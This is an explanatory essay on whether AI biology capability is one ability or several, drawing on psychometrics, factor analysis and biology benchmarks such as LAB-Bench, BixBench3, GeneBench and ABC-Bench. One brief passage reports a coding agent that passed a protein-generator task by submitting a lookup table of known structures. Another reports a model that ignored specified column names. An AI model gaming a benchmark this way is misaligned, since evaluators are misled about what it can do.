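# Is AI Capability in Biology One Ability or Several?

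## What it would mean for biology capability to be one dimension

Biology capability is how well an AI system can do the work of biology, which includes recalling facts, reading papers and figures, planning and correcting laboratory procedures, and analysing data. AI developers report on it when they release a new model, and governments follow it because knowledge that helps people cure diseases can also help people cause them. Both often treat it as a single quantity, so that one model can be "better at biology" than another. Whether they are right depends on the evidence and on which of several meanings they give to "one quantity". Psychologists have faced the same problem with human intelligence since Charles Spearman began analysing test scores in 1904, and people who evaluate AI have borrowed many of their concepts.

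### Models, agents and scores

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and produces new text in response to instructions. An agent is a language model that can take several steps and use tools to finish a task, for example by searching a database or writing and running code. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight.

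A model cannot run code by itself. It needs a harness, the software around it that gives it instructions, tools, memory and time limits. Terminology varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and the code that connects them to the model. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tests and grades the results. It also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

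A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) describes two that biologists use. LAB-Bench is a large set of multiple-choice questions on practical research skills, such as reasoning about the literature, searching databases, interpreting figures and manipulating sequences. BixBench gives an agent a realistic scenario in computational biology and requires it to explore a dataset, analyse it in several steps and interpret the result.

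A score is the rule's result for one model, often the percentage of tasks the model solved. Models do not give the same output every time, so testers usually average several runs. Vals AI, a company that tests models, runs its bioinformatics tasks in the Terminus 2 harness and allows 200 turns and four hours per task. It reports the mean of three complete runs with its standard error. A ranking lists models in order of score but does not show how far apart their scores are.

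Equal scores can come from solving different tasks. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, GPT-5.5 had the same overall pass rate under two harnesses but solved different tasks under each.

### A dimension, and three claims about it

A dimension is an unobserved quantity on which models differ, estimated from their scores. Psychologists call this a latent variable. Extraversion is one example, which they infer from answers to a questionnaire. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the basic statistical idea that if one latent variable underlies a set of scores, the scores become independent of each other once that variable is held fixed. Suppose a group of AI models all have the same biology ability. If that ability is the only thing the tasks have in common, knowing which of these models did best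 on recall doesn't help predict which did best on data analysis.

Someone who says that biology capability is one dimension could be making any of these claims:

- Statistical: one number per model reproduces its scores across biology tasks.
- Causal: one underlying ability produces those scores.
- Practical: one number is enough for a given decision.

*AI Cartography* (2026), a study of how benchmarks relate to one another, puts the statistical claim in a form that researchers can test. Measure each score from the average for its test item. Then

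y = λg + ε

where y is a model's score on the item, g is that model's single number, λ (the loading) is how steeply scores on this item rise with g, and ε is whatever remains. Each item has its own λ, but a model has the same g everywhere. The opposite extreme gives every benchmark a separate factor, uncorrelated with all the others, which *AI Cartography* describes as the naive assumption of many leaderboards. There is plenty of room between the two, and the claim is a matter of degree anyway. According to *unidim*, a paper on measuring whether a test has one dimension, a test with more than three items can never be truly unidimensional, and the thing to assess is how close it comes.

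The causal claim is about what produces the score. Borsboom and colleagues contrast two kinds of measurement. In a dominance questionnaire, the trait causes people's answers. Socioeconomic status is instead a composite that researchers build from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise changes a person's status without being caused by it. Psychologists call the first kind of measurement reflective and the second formative, and a biology score could be either.

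Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes much the same distinction for AI in general in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ("Claudiness" is a joking name for a smaller pattern in the scores, typical of Claude models). In its "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In its "contingent" world, there are many abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want all of the results. Epoch AI concludes that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

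### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator tests three models, each from a different developer, on recall (answering factual questions from memory), protocol repair (finding and correcting the mistake in a written laboratory procedure) and data analysis using code. The percentages are made up.

| Model | Recall | Protocol repair | Data analysis by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| B | 75 | 60 | 45 |
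| C | 60 | 45 | 30 |

The models rank in the same order in every column. The table also fits the statistical claim exactly, because adding one number per model to the task averages reproduces all nine scores. The task averages are 75, 60 and 45, and the numbers are +15 for A, 0 for B and −15 for C.

Each developer had three teams. One collected textbooks and papers, another paid laboratory scientists to write faulty protocols with corrections, and the third built practice environments in which the model wrote code to analyse sequencing data and received a reward for correct answers. Each team's work improved one skill and had no effect on the other two. A's developer had the most money and spread it evenly across the teams, and C's had the least. So the causal claim is false, because the nearest thing to a common cause of the scores is the developer's budget, which is not an ability of the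 model. If A's coding team worked for another year, only A's score in the right-hand column would change.

In practice, a laboratory can use the single number to choose the best of the three models for any of these tasks. But the number doesn't help C's developer decide which team needs more money.

Suppose A's score for data analysis falls from 60 to 20, so that A goes from first place to last in that column but stays first in the other two. The statistical claim then fails, because a higher number has to mean a better score on every task, and A's number would have to be above B's to fit recall but below B's to fit data analysis. Redoing the sum with the new averages gives A about 38 for data analysis, which is 18 points too high, and puts its recall and protocol repair scores 9 points too low each.

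The causal claim was false before the change and is still false. But the reversal would give an evaluator who did not know about the teams evidence against it, because if a single ability alone produced all the scores, only chance could reverse the ranking. The reversal would still be consistent with a weaker claim, that models have one broad ability and A also had a separate problem, such as a harness that kept running out of time. The practical claim now holds for some users and not others. A librarian who needs factual answers can still go by the average, where A remains slightly ahead of B (62 to 60). A laboratory that goes by the same average and buys A to analyse its sequencing data gets the worst of the three models for that task. This case is plausible, since *Same Biology, Different Scores* reports preliminary evidence that rankings can flip when a task requires code.

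### A hard task and a different task

In the original table, every model scores 30 points lower on data analysis than on recall, but the models rank in the same order on both. Data analysis is harder, and difficulty is a property of the task that shifts every model's score in the same direction. A task draws on a different ability when success depends on something that varies between models separately from what the other tasks measure. This changes which models do well, which the average score can't show.

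When pass-or-fail tasks differ only in difficulty, a model that passes a hard one also passes all the easier ones. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale, and perfect cases are rare. If a model regularly passes a harder task and fails an easier one, difficulty alone doesn't explain its results.

Real results contain both kinds of task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering rather than biology, ran seven models five times on each task. All seven scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on the hardest task, which concerns a compiler. But on 14 other tasks, the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at least 40 points apart, with Claude ahead on 8 and Astra on 6. With only five runs per task, some of those gaps may be due to luck, but differences in difficulty cannot explain why each model leads on some tasks.

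The compiler task also shows a limit of the method. The task may be an extreme case of ordinary programming, or it may require a skill that all seven models lack. The scores would be the same either way, because a dimension is something on which models differ, and models don't differ in a skill that all or none of them have.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and find several dimensions where there is only one. Wherry and Gaylord's *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests* discusses Ferguson's 1941 demonstration that items of varying difficulty can appear to have more than one factor even when their content is homogeneous. With pass-or-fail items, nearly everyone passes a very easy one and nearly everyone fails a very hard one, so the two cannot correlate strongly, whatever they measure. Items then cluster by difficulty. In biology, the coding tasks are often also the hard ones,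 so an analyst could find a "coding dimension" that reflects only difficulty. Including easy coding tasks and very hard recall questions would help separate the effect of coding from the effect of difficulty.

### What would count as evidence

A natural way to test the statistical claim is to hide one of a model's scores, estimate the model's number from the rest, and check whether that number predicts the hidden score. In the original table, A is 15 points ahead of B on both recall and protocol repair, and B scores 45 on data analysis, so the prediction for A is 60, which is correct. After the change, the prediction is still 60, but the true score is 20. A real test needs many models and tasks, and enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

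The answer also depends on which models are in the sample. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) compared 18 models on biological images and found that strong models were strong on all four of the benchmark's components, while the median model moved 5.5 places in the rankings between components. A single score might therefore describe the leading models well, or separate them from the weakest, but describe the models in the middle poorly.

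A good fit, however, is weak evidence for the causal claim. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration by Wood in which people tossed coins and the results, treated as answers to test items, fit a standard one-dimensional model perfectly. They also cite a proof that a model with a given number of distinct types predicts the same averages and correlations as a factor model with one dimension fewer. If AI models came in two types, good and bad at biology, their scores could therefore show the same correlations as scores that reflect a continuous scale. Extracting a principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, does not help either because, as Borsboom (2006) observes, the scores "cause" the component much as item scores cause their total.

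Even real positive correlations among all tests can have more than one cause. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) shows that they can emerge when separate mental processes strengthen each other during development, without any general ability.

Intervening gives better evidence. Borsboom and colleagues point out that platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could, so height works the same way within one person as it does between people. Nobody has shown this for intelligence, and they argue that even a thousand clean replications of differences between people would not show it. AI developers are better placed to test this because they can train a model further on one skill and then retest the others. If recall improves and protocol repair does not improve at all, a single shared ability is hard to defend. Improvement in both would be less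 conclusive, because separate skills that help each other would produce the same result.

Epoch AI suggests another test, which is to check whether scores follow general capability on a benchmark that covers something unusual and whose questions were not in the training data. But outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot say what is unusual for it.

The practical claim can hold without a perfect fit or a common cause. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) treats the general factor as an index with no causal role. If so, the choice between indices is pragmatic and depends mainly on how well each one predicts. The claim can be tested by measuring how often people who have only the single number decide differently from people who have all the scores, and how much worse their outcomes are when they do. For some decisions, a single score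 is clearly not enough even before such a test. When an agent fails a biology task, its developer has to choose between better tools and better training, and *Same Biology, Different Scores* argues that the right choice depends on whether the agent lacked the knowledge or could not execute the code. An overall score does not distinguish between these two failures, even if it accurately predicts whether the agent will fail again.

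## The skills that biology benchmark tasks require

An agent can fail a biology task for reasons besides missing knowledge and failed code. A task's demands are the skills and resources anyone would need to do it. Some biology tasks require little more than a good memory, while others require a database, a day of computing time or a robot.

LAB-Bench, the set of multiple-choice questions on practical research skills, covers many of these demands. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor, describes LAB-Bench's eight families of task. The right-hand column of the table below adds the main demand of each.

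| Family | What the model has to do | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Answer a question whose answer is in one particular research paper | Finding the paper and reasoning over its full text |
| SuppQA | Answer from the extra files that accompany a paper | Opening and searching files in many formats |
| DbQA | Answer from specific entries in one or more biological databases | Access to the database |
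| FigQA | Interpret a scientific figure supplied as an image | Reading a figure |
| TableQA | Interpret a table supplied as an image | Reading a table |
| ProtocolQA | Find what is wrong in a laboratory procedure that contains an error | Knowing what each step is for |
| SeqQA | Answer questions about DNA and protein sequences | Handling long strings of letters exactly |
| CloningScenarios | Answer a question about a realistic project that joins and copies DNA | Planning and interpreting several linked steps |

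### Recalling, finding and reading

None of the eight families tests only recall. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two collections of very hard exam-style questions, come closer to that, and Laurent and colleagues describe benchmarks of this kind as largely measuring rote knowledge.

Whether a question requires recall or search depends partly on the model and its tools. A model with a search engine can look up a fact it never learned, and a model trained on a database entry may answer a DbQA question about it from memory. Laurent and colleagues therefore chose more obscure entries for their new version of DbQA.

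FigQA gives the model the figure, but a scientist usually has to find the right paper and then the right figure in it. The new version comes in three forms, which supply the figure, the whole paper or neither, so evaluators can tell whether a model fails because it can't read the figure or because it can't find it.

### Protocols and sequences

Repairing a protocol requires no code and, in principle, no tools. An expert writes such a task by changing one step of a working protocol, such as the incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The expert then describes the bad result and asks which error would cause it. Answering requires knowing what the step does and reasoning backwards from the result. But some protocols come from public websites, so a model that has memorized the original could spot the change without understanding it.

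Sequence tasks are almost the reverse, because they are easy to understand but require exact answers. When a model looks for a short pattern in 3,000 letters of DNA, one wrong letter ruins the answer. A few lines of code can find the pattern perfectly, so a model needs either unusual accuracy or the ability to run code. Even sequence tasks require several different skills. Laurent and colleagues found that models did worst on subtasks that involve picking out a particular stretch of a longer sequence, such as designing primers (short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of the stretch to copy). Models did better at judging properties of a whole sequence, such as its complexity.

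### Analysing data

Code is only part of what data analysis demands. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, sort analyses by the kind of claim they support:

- Descriptive: summarise the measurements.
- Exploratory: look for patterns that suggest a hypothesis.
- Inferential: test a claim about the wider world and state the uncertainty.
- Predictive: estimate values that nobody has measured.
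- Causal: estimate how an intervention changes an outcome.
- Mechanistic: explain the process that produced the result.

Each of the 50 artificial datasets supports questions of all six kinds, so that a difference in scores between kinds would not simply reflect a difference between datasets. When models had to write their own answers, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 95% of descriptive questions, 47% of mechanistic ones and 35% of predictive ones. Kimi K2.5 scored lower on descriptive questions (85%) but much higher on mechanistic ones (70%). Only one of the five subject areas is biology, so the figures describe scientific data analysis in general.

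Every question also had a multiple-choice version, and the format affected scores. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 41% to 77% on mechanistic questions when it could choose from a list. GPT-5.4 fell from 53% to 41% on causal questions, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the options encourage superficial pattern matching. Choosing an answer requires different skills from producing one, which is what most of LAB-Bench's successor requires.

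Shi and colleagues also classified the models' mistakes. More advanced models were better at identifying which data and variables a question was about, but they still chose unsuitable analyses, misjudged how variables were related and drew conclusions the evidence did not support.

### Carrying a long analysis through

A long analysis requires many such choices in a row. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 103 problems in genetics and related fields. Each problem has between 3 and 13 decision points, where a plausible but wrong choice changes the final answer.

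In one problem, the agent has to find which of 60 genetic variants is most strongly associated with cholesterol, and how large the effect is. It gets simulated data for 520 people whom a clinic invited for a blood test. Some take statins, which lower their cholesterol, so the agent has to estimate their untreated levels from a smaller group with older records. People with high cholesterol were more likely to attend, so the agent has to give extra weight to attendees who resemble the people who stayed away. It also has to remove two variants with faulty data. Agents often used a rough substitute for untreated cholesterol, or treated the absent people as ordinary missing data. Each of these steps takes only a little code, and the difficulty is in recognizing that it is necessary.

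The best standard model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 25% of the time, averaged over the problems. Pass rates fell as the number of decision points rose, but this could happen even if long analyses don't need a separate ability. For example, if an agent makes each decision correctly 80% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it will get all 3 right in a 3-decision problem 51% of the time, all 6 right in a 6-decision problem 26% of the time, and all 13 right in a 13-decision problem 5% of the time.

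Li and Ho read the reasoning that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reported and found that in most failures the agent had spotted the warning sign but not changed the analysis accordingly. In one case, GPT-5.4 corrected the sign of a genetic effect for an intermediate calculation, then reported the uncorrected sign in its answer. If that is typical, acting on a diagnosis is a separate skill from making one. However, the evidence comes from a manual reading of reasoning from two models by one developer, and a model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced its answer.

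Later benchmarks put more weight on this kind of judgement. *GeneBench-Pro* has 129 harder problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, it is meant to test skills such as handling ambiguity, revising assumptions and knowing when a result is ready to support a decision. *LifeSciBench*, also from OpenAI, covers seven kinds of work, including handling evidence and analysis, and grades the reasoning as well as the answer.

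### One gene-expression task, step by step

A single task can require most of these skills at once. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives the complete instructions for a task about a gene called *tcer-1* in the worm *C. elegans*. The agent receives raw sequencing data from three samples each of normal worms and of two strains in which the gene is mutated. It must determine how losing the gene affects messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries the instructions for making proteins, and small RNAs, which help to regulate other genes.

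The table breaks the task into eight steps and gives examples of what could go wrong at each. It does not show how often these failures occur.

| Step | Biological knowledge | Reasoning | Programming | Tool access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Install the required programs | | | Versions that conflict | A package the agent can't download |
| 2. Match each data file to its group of worms | | Samples mixed up | | |
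| 3. Clean the mRNA data and count the reads for each gene | Not knowing how the sample preparation affects counting | | Wrong settings | Too little memory or time |
| 4. Sort the small RNAs into classes and count them | Classes confused | | A faulty filter | Too little memory or time |
| 5. Compare each mutant strain with normal worms | Misunderstanding the statistical test | Comparison made in the wrong direction | Wrong settings | |
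| 6. List the genes that changed at least twofold in both strains | | A change in one strain counted as a change in both | A faulty filter | |
| 7. Find genes whose small RNAs fell while their mRNA rose, and the reverse | Wrong set of target genes | The two directions confused | Gene names that don't match | |
| 8. Write the 14 result files | | | Wrong columns or format | |

The biological knowledge needed in step 3 is easy to miss. The instructions describe the mRNA libraries as directional, meaning the data preserve which strand of DNA each RNA came from. The counting program has a setting for this, but the method guidance doesn't mention it. An agent that doesn't know what "directional" implies can get wrong counts without any error message, and those counts affect steps 5, 6 and 7.

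The task instructions name the programs, the reference genome, the statistical test and the thresholds. Without that guidance, many more entries would be listed under biological knowledge, even though the scientific question and the data would be the same.

Claude Opus 5 failed at step 8 because of formatting errors, which it also made in two other tasks. In one of those two, it replaced the column names specified in the instructions with its own, so the grading program treated the columns as missing. This is a failure to follow instructions, which doesn't fit well under any of the four headings.

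### BixBench3

The worm task is one of 20 in BixBench3. Edison Scientific, which builds AI for research, released the benchmark in August 2026. Each task comes from a published study. The agent gets the research objective, guidance on methods and an average of 67 GB of raw data, and has to reproduce the study's results as data files, which Koch and colleagues call artifacts. The 20 tasks require 138 artifacts in all.

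A program compares each artifact with the published version. For a table of gene counts, it checks whether the agent has the right genes, the right samples and the right numbers, scores each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the three scores together. An artifact passes at 0.80 or above. Koch and colleagues chose this threshold after experts rated 25 artifacts, because the ones the experts judged to preserve the main biological meaning scored 0.80 on average. Since 0.80 is an average, some artifacts that experts would accept probably fail. A task's score is the share of its artifacts that pass.

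Koch and colleagues ran 13 models on all 20 tasks, with up to 24 hours per attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score (0.48), followed by Kimi K3 (0.47), then GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 0.46). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.00. Claude Opus 5 came seventh with 0.41, but when Koch and colleagues left out the three tasks with formatting errors, it scored 0.455 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.458. Each model attempted each task only once, so small gaps near the top are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

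Scores fell sharply on the largest datasets. The average was 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of data, 0.34 between 50 and 100 GB, and 0.10 above 100 GB. With a large dataset, the agent has to plan its use of disk space, memory and time. But the tasks also differed in scientific field and type of data, and models did worse in neuroscience and cell biology than in microbiology or immunology. With 20 tasks, the effect of size is hard to separate from these other differences.

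The number of sequential steps had a less regular effect. Agents passed 30% of artifacts one step from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those three or more steps away. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate over a long chain. This would explain the drop to 24% but not the rise from 30% to 44%, since agents make the two-step artifacts from the one-step ones. The rise may occur because some kinds of artifact are easier to match than others. For example, a list of genes that changed can be nearly right even when many of the underlying counts are slightly off.

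Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each attempt with any of ten kinds of failure. Stopping too early and repeating the same failed command were each about twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as among all attempts. Of the 65 best attempts, only one stopped too early and none got stuck repeating a command. Attempts took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and the best models were not the most expensive.

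None of the ten labels refers to a lack of biological knowledge, which makes sense because the instructions supply the methods. The closest labels are misreading the data and substituting the wrong method. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can decide which analyses are worth doing. A score of 0.48 therefore mainly measures how well an agent carries out a plan that biologists made.

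### Designing DNA and directing a robot

In ABC-Bench (June 2026), the agent has to produce something that would work in a laboratory. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, describe two tasks built around Gibson assembly, a standard way of joining pieces of DNA whose ends overlap:

- Fragment design: divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and that would join up correctly. The agent can write and run code.
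- Liquid handling: write a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out the assembly. The agent can also search the web and test its program in a simulator. Grading covers the volumes, the equipment, the transfers of liquid and the incubation.

Models did worst on a third task, which tests a dual-use skill, one with both harmful and legitimate uses. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a published method to follow.

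The human comparison group were biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, at least a year of laboratory work with DNA, and at least two years of Python programming. Each had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. The experts averaged 0.33 on fragment design (12 people) and 0.20 on liquid handling (9 people). The eight models' averages ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 on fragment design and from 0.51 to 1.00 on liquid handling, excluding attempts they refused.

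The twelve experts' scores on fragment design fell into two groups. Kimi K2.5's score of 0.75 put it at the 58th percentile of the experts, so five of them scored at least that high. Because the experts averaged only 0.33, the other seven must have scored close to zero.

The experts made biological mistakes, such as ruling out stretches of DNA that would have made suitable overlaps, and programming errors, where the code did not do what they intended. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before grading, but a biologist with a sound design could still score as badly as one with a poor design if the code was faulty.

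Liu and colleagues accept that the comparison may be unfair to the experts, because a biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, not by writing a script. They also say an agent can do most of what the tasks require by writing code. So the gap between models and experts is partly a gap in programming and doesn't show that the models know more biology.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a program written by a model would work on a real robot. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, and a commercial kit with harmless test DNA. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's deck, and told it which wells held which liquids and how concentrated the DNA was. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program. If the program would not compile, the assistant passed on the error message so the model could revise the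 program, but changed nothing else.

They did this three times, and sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA correctly every time. The model did better here than in the simulated version. Liu and colleagues think this is because in the simulated version the model did not always use the simulator to check its work, whereas here the assistant kept returning error messages until the program compiled. With this help, the model no longer had to decide to test its own program. Three runs with one model and one kit show that the skill can carry over to a real laboratory, but not how reliably.

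### Why different demands do not prove different abilities

Tasks that require different skills don't necessarily measure different dimensions. Protocol repair and sequence handling require different skills, but one number per model could still reproduce the scores on both, as it did in the invented example of developers with three separate teams. So a list of the skills that tasks require shows only that several abilities could exist.

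There is no single correct list of these skills. LAB-Bench sorts tasks by the material a scientist works with, Shi and colleagues by the type of claim, and *LifeSciBench* by the stage of work. Each scheme is reasonable, and the same task could fall into a different group under each. We can't tell from the content of the tasks which grouping, if any, matches how models differ.

An agent may also score well without using the skill a task was designed to test. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build and train their own versions of published biological AI tools. One of these tools generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored about as well as the original, but it was a lookup table of known structures rather than a trained generator. Classifying that task by its instructions would therefore credit the agent with a skill it did not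 use.

The ABC-Bench results are weak evidence that some of the skills biology tasks require vary independently across models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored almost the same on fragment design, at 0.96 and 0.94. On liquid handling, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.51 and Gemini scored 1.00, a gap too large to explain by chance variation between runs. But this is one pair picked from eight models, and two tasks are not enough to tell whether the gap reflects a separate ability to program robots or just a habit of submitting programs without testing them.

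## The statistical case for a general factor

Researchers can use the scores of dozens of models on ten or more benchmarks to check which scores rise and fall together. A general factor is a single underlying variable that is positively related to scores on every benchmark in a set, and several studies have found a strong one in the scores of language models. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, general science, office work and other subjects rather than biology specifically, so the results may not hold within biology.

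### From scores to correlations

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each of N models and a column for each of K benchmarks. Benchmarks use different scales, so the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If Z is the standardised table, then

R = ZᵀZ / (N − 1)

is the correlation matrix, a K-by-K table that holds the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. When all the correlations are positive, psychologists speak of a positive manifold. Human intelligence tests have one, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

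### Principal components

A principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The first component uses the weights that make the sum vary most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If w is the list of weights, the variance of the sum is wᵀRw. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, up to a total of K components.

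The variances of the components are the eigenvalues of R, e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ … ≥ e_K. They add up to K because each standardised benchmark contributes a variance of 1, so the first component's share of the variance is e₁/K. This share ranges from 1/K, when the benchmarks are uncorrelated and every eigenvalue is 1, to 1, when they all give identical results and the first eigenvalue is K and the rest are 0.

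A first principal component that explains a large share of the variance isn't enough to establish a single dimension, as two hypothetical sets of four benchmarks show. In set 1, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 2/3. Set 2 has two recall benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, which correlate at 0.8 within each type and 0.6 across types. The first component explains 75% of the variance in both sets, even though the benchmarks in set 2 form two groups.

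The first component in both sets gives each benchmark a weight of ½, so its variance is a quarter of the sum of all the entries in R:

- Set 1: ¼ × (4 + 12 × 2/3) = 3
- Set 2: ¼ × (4 + 4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.6) = 3

Now give the first two benchmarks a weight of +½ and the other two −½. In set 2, this component measures whether a model is better at recall or at coding:

- Set 1: ¼ × (4 + 4 × 2/3 − 8 × 2/3) = 1/3
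- Set 2: ¼ × (4 + 4 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.6) = 0.6

| | Set 1 (all correlations 2/3) | Set 2 (two pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| First component's share | 75% | 75% |
| Effective number of dimensions | 1.71 | 1.69 |

The first component accounts for 75% of the variance in both sets, even though recall and coding are partly separate in set 2. The sets differ in their remaining eigenvalues, which are all equal in set 1 but include one larger than the rest in set 2.

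The last row of the table uses a formula from Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which divides the square of the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. The result is 1 when one component accounts for all the variance and K when K components share it equally. It is slightly lower for set 2, even though that set has two kinds of benchmark, so neither of these one-number summaries is enough to determine whether there is one dimension.

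### Factor analysis

A component is made of the scores themselves, including anything peculiar to one benchmark, such as mislabelled answers or luck. Factor analysis instead splits each score into a part that it shares with other benchmarks and a part that it doesn't. It extends the earlier equation y = λg + ε to k factors:

z = Λf + ε

Here z lists a model's K standardised scores, f lists its values on the k factors, Λ is the table of loadings, and ε is the part unique to each benchmark. If the equation holds, the correlation matrix has the form

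R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ holds the correlations between the factors, and Ψ holds the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The analyst looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the observed correlations.

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Set 1 fits this model exactly if every loading is √(2/3), or about 0.82. The factor then accounts for 67% of the variance. The first principal component accounts for 75% because it also includes some of the variance unique to individual benchmarks.

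One factor can't reproduce the correlations in set 2. If there were only one, the correlation within the recall pair times the correlation within the coding pair would equal the product of all four loadings. So would the product of two correlations between the pairs, as long as each benchmark is used once. But the first product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the second is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Two factors fit set 2 exactly. Each pair of benchmarks has its own factor, with loadings of about 0.89, and the two factors correlate at 0.75. A model with a general factor also fits exactly. In that model, the general factor accounts for 60% of the variance in every benchmark, a smaller factor for each pair accounts for 20%, and the remaining 20% is unique to each benchmark. Because both models predict the same correlations, we can't use the correlations to determine whether set 2 reflects two closely related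 abilities or one general ability with two specialities.

### Parallel analysis

Real tables are small enough for unrelated benchmarks to correlate by chance, so the first eigenvalue will exceed 1 even when there is no common dimension. Parallel analysis allows for this by comparing the real table with many tables of random numbers that have the same N and K. The analyst keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables, then tests the second factor against the random second eigenvalues in the same way, and so on until a factor fails. An older method, the Kaiser rule, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

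Both methods would find one factor in set 2. The eigenvalues of random data average 1, so the second of four will be close to 1 or slightly above it, and set 2's second eigenvalue is only 0.6. Testing more models wouldn't change this, because the random eigenvalues get closer to 1 as the sample grows. A strong general factor accounts for so much of the variance that a real second factor may not pass the threshold. A one-factor result from parallel analysis is therefore good evidence that the benchmarks share something, but much weaker evidence that they share only one thing.

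### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023, and many were versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A method that balances fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so the factors were much more separate than the two in set 2. However, the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, which Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models.

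Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, taking 3,862 models from a public repository and removing near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests were all positively correlated with one another. They had a general factor and a smaller factor that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. According to Krakauer, the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

More recent studies have found an even stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The highest loading was 0.943, for GPQA Diamond (a selection of GPQA's science questions), and the lowest was 0.768, for Humanity's Last Exam. Squaring these loadings gives the share of variance the factor accounted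 for, which was 89% for GPQA Diamond and 59% for Humanity's Last Exam. Smaller factors could still account for some of the remaining 25% of the overall variance, as set 2 shows.

When Epoch AI analysed the benchmarks behind its capability index (a single number per model, estimated from many benchmarks), the first component explained only about half the variance. These benchmarks were more varied, and included tests of computer use, video and games as well as exam questions. Many scores were also missing, because few models have been tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are.

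Every benchmark Epoch AI listed for the first component had a positive weight. The second component, which it named "Claudiness", was only borderline when compared with random data. It had positive weights for office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights for video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

In a separate study, Epoch AI correlated the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. Correlations were only a little higher within a category, such as coding, than across categories, with medians of 0.79 and 0.68. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, though, so individual correlations are very uncertain.

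The index itself assumes one dimension. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This approach resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that give the chance of solving a task from ability and difficulty. Some of these statistical models allow several abilities.

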